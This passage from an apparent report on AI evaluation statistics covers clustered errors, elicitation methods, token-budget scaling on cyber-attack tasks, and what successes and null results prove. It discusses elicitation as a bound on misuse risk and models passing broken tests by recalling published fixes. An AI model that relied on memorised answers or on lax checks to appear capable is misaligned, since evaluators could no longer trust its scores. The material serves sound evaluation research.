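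On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, 3.05 times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so evaluators have to calculate the correction rather than guess it from a test's format.

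Different wordings of the same question also form a group. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training changes how models tend to behave. For two of the tests, Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each, making 180 prompts, but treated only the 30 questions as independent. Many evaluators are less careful, and Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

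Repeated runs of the same task are also a group, and the right interval for them depends on whether the claim is about new problems or the ones tested. In the LeetCode experiment, five runs on each of 99 problems gave 495 results per model and prompt. Treating these as 495 independent results would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. The same interval would be about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems tested, because it would treat lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

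### A humanoid robot and ten tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how much grouping among episodes can matter. The benchmarking firm gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with a camera and two three-fingered hands. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Its headline score was 71.0 because the scoring also gives credit for partial progress. If the 100 episodes were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be 4.9 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 71%.

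The 100 episodes covered ten tasks, with ten episodes each. The tasks included playing a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a washing machine. If all the episodes of a task had the same outcome, the test would amount to ten observations, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.39/10}$, or about 15 percentage points.

The actual results came close to this extreme. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode. No model put any laundry in the washing machine. These five tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. However the other 21 are divided among the remaining five tasks, the clustered formula gives a standard error of between about 11 and 15 points. The interval for a claim about household and light industrial tasks in general therefore extends at least 20 points either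 way, even if the ten tasks represent them as well as a random sample would.

The score is much more precise as a measure of these ten tasks alone. Results on half of them did not vary, and chance variation between episodes on the rest contributes less than 4 points of standard error. Someone who wants a robot to play the toy piano can be fairly confident, but the 61% is of little use for predicting performance on an eleventh task.

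A model's ten scored episodes of a task are also linked because they all started from a copy of the same notes and code, which the model wrote when it practised the task five times before scoring. The rooms, lighting and layout changed between episodes, but a mistake in the notes could spoil all ten. To measure how much this matters, Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the practice as well as the episodes.

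### Comparing two systems

People often use evaluations to decide which of two models is better. Miller gives an example with invented scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. Counting wins favors Dreadnought, but the intervals for both of its leads include zero. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, and the interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

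When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the average difference. Without any extra testing, this usually gives a narrower interval than comparing the two models' average scores, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and subtracting removes that shared variation.

Detecting small gaps still takes many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation contains an arithmetic error. Miller's assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not 1/9, which lowers the result to about 730 questions. Most evaluations in use have fewer questions than either figure, or not many more. In the LeetCode results, Zhou and colleagues found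 that 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to show which model was better.

Even a very large test can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so could not compare the models question by question, which might have separated some of these pairs.

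In the robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Whether that lead would carry over to other tasks depends on how the 18 extra successes were distributed. The models tied on walking, which both did well, and on laundry, which both did badly. If the 18 were spread roughly evenly over the other eight tasks, the clustered standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. If Astra gained nine successes on each of two tasks and none elsewhere, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the confidence interval for the difference would include zero.

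An evaluator can also test a comparison method by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan drew two independent samples of answers from the same model and checked that the measured difference between them was zero. If a method produces a difference in this test, it will also produce spurious differences between other models.

### Small evaluations

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Averages of only a few scores may not. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova showed that such intervals fail on small benchmarks and advised against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

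If a system succeeds in all ten of its trials, $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$ is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Zero successes likewise give an interval from 0% to 0%. A system with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all ten trials 35% of the time, and each time the interval will miss the true rate. Across all possible outcomes for this system, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

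Statisticians have had better methods since the 1920s and 1930s, and Chandrahas's software includes two. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that success rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. It contains every success rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. After ten successes in ten trials, for example, it contains every success rate $p$ for which $p^{10}$ is at least 0.025, so it runs from about 69% to 100%.

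| Successes in 10 trials | Bell-curve interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

So a system that plays the wrong melody in three episodes out of ten could still get Astra's perfect score on the toy piano. Both of the better methods also assume independent trials, so they don't correct for grouping.

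*TASTE*, a test of judgment about research, has 92 questions, and its scores are easy to misread without error bars. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built it by asking ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a language model, then keeping pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Models had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the weakest of the 19 models scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time.

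The interval for each model extends about 10 points either way. Only Fable 5 scores above the range that guessing could produce, and only narrowly. With 19 models in the comparison, one of them might land just above that range by luck. The weakest model scored below chance, but still within that range, so its score doesn't show that its judgment is worse than a coin flip. Baig and colleagues say that so few pairs make it hard to rank the models.

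The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 92 pairs came from only 50 proposals. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, and a model that misjudges one of those can lose several points. Baig and colleagues set the limit of ten after finding that one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it from 85 pairs by combining scores from researchers who had often not seen both proposals. A more usual method, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

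In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 independent pairs, a below-chance score is unlikely to result from guessing only if the model gets 36 or fewer right (39%). That threshold is lower if the pairs overlap.

A score that is truly below chance would be informative, because the model would have to be tracking something that the researchers disliked or ignored. The August results show signs of this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which leaves only about 4 right among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Baig and colleagues think that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which they had told the researchers not to focus on. When they hid the question, the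 models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. That fits their explanation, but the improvement is only about three pairs per model, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 out of 18 runs from 6% to 48%.

A small evaluation can support a conclusion if the effect is large and the claim is no stronger than the interval allows. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used only eight tasks to measure how well models design experiments in AI research. The score is a ratio of computing time, so a model that reaches an expert's result with half the computing time scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval lies above 1, which supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than the experts on tasks like these. But its true advantage could be as small as 15%, so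 the data don't support the claim that it was twice as efficient.

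## How the effort put into a test changes its result

A confidence interval accounts for luck and for the choice of tasks, but not for a poor set-up. If an evaluator gives a model a confusing prompt or cuts it off too early, more trials will only narrow the interval around a score that is too low. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can. An evaluator can train the model further, or leave the model unchanged and improve the prompt, add worked examples, provide better tools and a better scaffold, or allow more computation on each task.

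### Prompts, worked examples and further training

Improving the prompt, the text that the model starts from, helps most when the old prompt left out something the model had no way to know. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, tested a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on programs that contained a security flaw. Their prompt came from an existing benchmark and did not mention that solving the task meant finding the flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, the model's score with 20 attempts per task rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 out of 1. Large models can be just as sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4.5's results in Jones and Bergen's games depended heavily on whether the prompt gave it a character to play.

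Worked examples show a model what a good answer looks like. They matter most for a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. METR (2024) put a short demonstration of an agent at work into the prompt for the base version of GPT-4, and the model succeeded at 5% of a varied set of 195 tasks. METR gave no score without the demonstration, so the result doesn't show how much the demonstration helped. METR spent only a day or two on the prompt and thought the model would probably score higher with a better one.

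Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples. With the same simple scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 succeeded at 30% of the tasks. METR puts the gain at 26 points before rounding, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then tried to raise the success rate with new prompts, more tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

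METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has fine-tuned a model competently, other people can't easily get much better performance from it. But METR had tried only some of the known techniques, and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. It also stopped each run at 500,000 tokens. Its agents' success rates had levelled off by then, but some recent models are still improving at 100 times that many tokens.

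### A new scaffold for the same model

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small programs with security flaws. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. The test gave a model the program's entire source code and accepted only a bare answer, so the model could not write out its reasoning or try out ideas. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically difficult, since human experts work by repeated trial and correction. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason in writing, look through the code, run programs, watch the target program as it ran, and send its answers to an automatic checker. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from the 0.05 Meta had published to 1.00, with no change to the model.

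That comparison is between one attempt in the old set-up and ten or more in the new one. Glazunov and Brand also gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 attempts in the old set-up, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of trying again.

| Tests | Set-up | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Original | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
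| Memory corruption | Original, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | Original, with better crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from the scaffold. On the memory corruption tests, the scaffold hardly helped when the model had only one attempt, and the large gain appeared only when the model could try many times. Meta's published score on those tests was 0.16. Detecting crashes more consistently was enough alone to double it to 0.32, so part of the improvement came from the scoring. Some of the memory corruption problems also had an unintended easy solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

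The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on the buffer overflow tests, scoring 0.19 with 20 attempts in the old set-up and 0.21 in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought that small models struggled to use so many tools together, but they also suspected that the missing sentence in the prompt had lowered this model's score.

A new scaffold can also fail to raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with two commercial ones on software tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code did no better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did no better with GPT-5. Yet Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. The gain from a scaffold therefore depends on the tasks and on the scaffold it replaces. A more elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a gain, either. In one of METR's, the model simply takes an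 action, sees the result and takes another.

### Larger computing budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt. With a larger budget, the model can detect that an approach has failed and try another. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to replace the earlier parts of a long attempt with a summary.

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published evidence that the usual token budgets were too small for recent models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget, up to 50 million tokens, raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were not solved with 10 million tokens but were solved with up to 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

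AISI also tested seven models on longer simulated attacks, including one on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

Outside cybersecurity, the results vary much more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations. The table's last column converts each average gain into points per tenfold increase in the budget.

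| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

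The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the tested budget was only 37% larger than the top of the usual range, and scores were still climbing quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled but scores barely changed. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the experiment used only 12 of its problems, so each one is worth 8 points.

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope at the largest budget they tested, $B$:

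$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y(B)$ is the score at budget $B$, so the numerator is the number of points the last doubling added. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, which is about 0.3, converts this to points per tenfold increase. A curve counted as level if $g$ was below 1, so that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and so were all ten models that AISI had tested on its shorter cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

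On the simulated corporate network, the performance of the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Consistent with this, models in the experiment on Humanity's Last Exam gained 15.5 points from the larger budget when the scaffold showed them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

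Even the 8.3 comes from a generous scoring rule. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct answer, like pass@k, suits people who can recognise which answer is correct, but a patient with a medical question often can't.

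A fixed token budget also limits models most on long tasks, because in AISI's cyber tests and METR's software tests, tasks that take skilled people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that the 32-step network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter cyber tasks, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete tasks that take people about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens let them reach the same success rate on tasks that take people about 14 hours.

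### Protocols for elicitation

With so many choices to make, two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist meant to make the work more consistent. Before trying to improve a model's score, researchers establish a baseline, choose how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They keep development tasks separate from those used for the final measurement, and they record failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them. The rest of the checklist covers practical steps, such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying all the prompting methods that might help.

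Guidelines from METR (2024) are more specific about which failures should count. Evaluators first improve the set-up on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or a bug may cut off its instructions. Evaluators can fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
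- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but have to count any that remain in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. Evaluators can either patch these wherever they occur or work on them during practice and count the rest.

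Practice ends when no spurious failures are left and the evaluators have dealt with every major cause of failure. It can also end when they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try.

The accompanying protocol from METR (2024) sets a minimum budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For a 20-hour task and an expert who earns $50 an hour, the minimum is $2,000. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, which is below METR's minimum for any task that would take such an expert more than about 36 minutes.

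METR called its guidelines informed guesses. It had not yet used them for a full evaluation or tested whether failures really fall into these groups. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, since they may then record successes that never happened. Two years later, in July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, listed the protocol among the works to consult on testing agents.

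### What academic papers report

Outside specialist institutes, readers can seldom tell how much effort went into a test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract details from every abstract and from the 4,766 full texts they could obtain.

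Every paper had to name a model to be included, but many did not say which version. Gringras and Salahshoor classed 995 of the papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model. Only 207 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which could mean any of several models.

The papers reported elicitation even less often. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. When a model was able to use tools, 5.6% of full texts stated whether it was given any. About 72% described the prompting method, but only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model, and none of the 705 education papers did. Even so, Gringras and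 Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The tested models were also behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure is less certain than the ones on reporting, because most papers gave no test date and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened about 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points.

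A paper that tests an old model with a bare prompt may still reach a correct conclusion, but readers can infer less from it. If it reports that "AI" failed at diagnosis and doesn't mention reasoning or tools, a doctor can't tell whether the model in their hospital would fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they did not find that papers with negative conclusions had used significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones.

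### When to stop

The stopping problem is that a low score may always mean the evaluators stopped too soon, because someone could still try another prompt, write another tool or double the budget again.

Raising the budget until scores level off is expensive if they rise steadily. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Ten more doublings would raise the limit to 51 billion tokens and the cost to roughly $10,000 a run. Scores can't go above 100%, so the rise has to end, but nobody knows in advance where. Scores that level off in one scaffold may also rise again in another, so McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their set-up.

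Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a tiny budget, because almost nothing succeeds, and high again with a huge one, because much of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. It is lowest at a budget somewhere in between. That budget is sensible for someone who wants many tasks done, but it doesn't limit an attacker who needs to succeed only once and is willing to overpay.

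Evaluators only need to find what the relevant people could get a model to do, not the most it could ever do. A company choosing a model for its staff can test it with the prompts, tools and budget that the staff will have. For misuse, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the labour and skill of the evaluators with those of the people who might misuse the model. In one example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help from a model, the terrorists probably can't either. AISI likewise adjusts its effort to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of the people it is worried about.

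This makes the problem finite, but evaluators still have to judge their adversaries correctly. Skill alone is a poor guide to an attacker's token budget, since an unskilled attacker with money can buy more tokens. As tokens become cheaper, attackers will also be able to afford budgets that are out of reach today.

New methods will also appear, but Redwood Research thinks evaluators can handle these as long as the model stays secure on its developer's servers. The contractors can read the same published research as the terrorists and rerun the tests with each new method. If the scores rise, the developer can add safeguards.

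A model is much harder to evaluate once its weights are released, because anyone can keep a copy, fine-tune it and use it with scaffolds invented later. The developer can keep testing the model, but it can't recall the copies. Redwood Research doubts that any team could substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, and evaluators would have to match its future methods as well as its present ones.

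Under METR's protocol, a decision to release a model's weights has to allow for the fine-tuning that others may do later, so the developer has to forecast how much the model could improve. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes a measure from an earlier report, the compute-equivalent gain, that can express such improvements. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. AISI cites research that puts the gain from elicitation at 5 to 20 times. A cautious developer could therefore ask whether it would release a model trained with 20 times as much compute.

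Older models gained less than newer ones from larger token budgets, which is some reason to think that old weights can improve only so far. But someone who has the weights can also change the model itself, and the largest gain that METR measured, 26 points, came from fine-tuning. The factor of 20 describes methods that researchers have already tried, so it doesn't limit what people could achieve with a published model in three years.

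## What a success proves and what a failure proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluations can set a lower bound on an AI system's capabilities but not an upper bound. A system that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with further training, a new scaffold or another way of asking.

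A system that has genuinely completed a task can do it, at least once and under the conditions of the trial. A null result, in which an evaluation looks for a capability and does not find it, shows only that this procedure did not bring the capability out.

Barnett and Thiergart support the second premise mainly with cases of poor elicitation, such as GPT-4 Turbo's low score before Project Naptime. They add that a model can pick up a missing skill from text it reads during a task, so a model that is partly competent in a test may become fully competent later. A failure can also be weak evidence about the next system. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes giving GPT-5.5 a problem in quantum information theory that Yuen had left open in 2016. The model made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof that started where Yuen's own paper left off.

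### A success that settles a question

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is roughly that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. The proof also establishes two conjectures that follow from local smoothing, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Mathematicians had previously proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya in three. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, by the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The company announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

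*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A proof that passes this check shows that the conjecture is true, whether the model found it at once or after a thousand failures, so a second run would add nothing. The proof also shows that OpenAI's system, as OpenAI ran it that month, could prove a central conjecture of analysis, even if later attempts fail.

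A single success tells us much less about how reliably a system succeeds than about whether it can succeed at all. The lower bound it puts on the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If a system succeeds on its only attempt, its rate is at least 5% with 95% confidence, because a system with a lower rate would do this less than 5% of the time. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 0.005%.

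OpenAI had released another large batch of results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for this batch OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The company classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 6% of the 4,000. Any one of those solutions is a remarkable achievement, but a mathematician who picked a problem from the list at random would most likely have got no result. Local smoothing came in a separate release, so these figures don't give the success rate on problems like it.

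Anyone who relies on a Lean proof also has to know what it proves. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three checks: Lean must accept the proof, the proof must not add extra axioms, and the formal statement must match the claim in ordinary language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample.

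Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it will accept a correct proof of something weaker than the paper's main result. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's early October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

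### False successes

The first premise is about genuine successes, so evaluators have to establish that a success is genuine. If a system without the capability would appear to succeed with probability $\varepsilon$, one apparent success multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by at most $1/\varepsilon$. On a question with four possible answers, $\varepsilon$ is 25% for a guesser, so one right answer multiplies the odds by at most 4, and five in a row by at most about 1,000. For a long proof that a computer has checked, the chance of success by guessing is practically zero.

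Asking more questions doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already published, as the website Live in the Future recounts. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature, which is useful, but not that it could solve open problems. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, and Bloom, who had disputed the earlier claim, signed the companion paper.

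SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems used in several of the experiments above, has errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

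In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests rejected correct work because they required details that the problem description did not mention. One test would run only if the solution contained a function named `get_annotation`, which no programmer could have known from the description. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covered only one, so models that repaired that fault correctly still failed. A model that solved every other problem in the set and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the test had little room left to measure improvement.

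GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Code that a model writes from memory may be good, but it is poor evidence that the model can repair a fault nobody has repaired before.

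OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed about a third or more of the broken ones. They may have passed because the test was lax, or because they guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state. Running the same tasks again would not show which, because the tests would be just as lax and the models would usually remember the same answers. To find out, evaluators have to read the solutions or write new problems.

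### What a run of failures rules out

A null result can't show that a capability is absent under every possible procedure, but it does limit the success rate under the procedure used. Suppose a system fails in all $n$ of its trials. If its success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

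$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no successes in 50 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%. With no successes in 520 trials, the limit is 0.57%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 50 trials extends to 7.1%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

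The limit means that a system with a true rate of 6% or more would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 6%. Whether 6% is low enough depends on how many attempts other people will make. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Grouping weakens this limit too. If the 50 trials are ten runs on each of five tasks, and all runs on a task always have the same outcome, the upper limit rises to 45%. For milder grouping, Kaur uses the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of 0.1, groups of ten reduce the effective number of trials from 50 to about 26, which roughly doubles the limit. Kaur treats this only as an approximation and recommends modeling the grouping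 itself when publishing an interval.

### A test for absence

Evaluators often want to know whether a system's success rate is below a threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the true rate is at least the threshold $p_0$, and rejects that assumption only if the system succeeds so rarely that the result would be very unlikely at a true rate of $p_0$. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that the capability is absent.

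To show that a system's success rate is below 5%, with a 5% risk of error, an evaluator needs 59 trials without a success. But a system with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of having no successes in 59 trials, so the test would often fail to clear a system that is well below the threshold. Running more trials and allowing a few successes makes this less likely.

| Trials | Most successes allowed | Chance of clearing a system with a 1% rate |
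|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The last column is the power of the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited null results had too little power at the thresholds implied by policy claims about those results.

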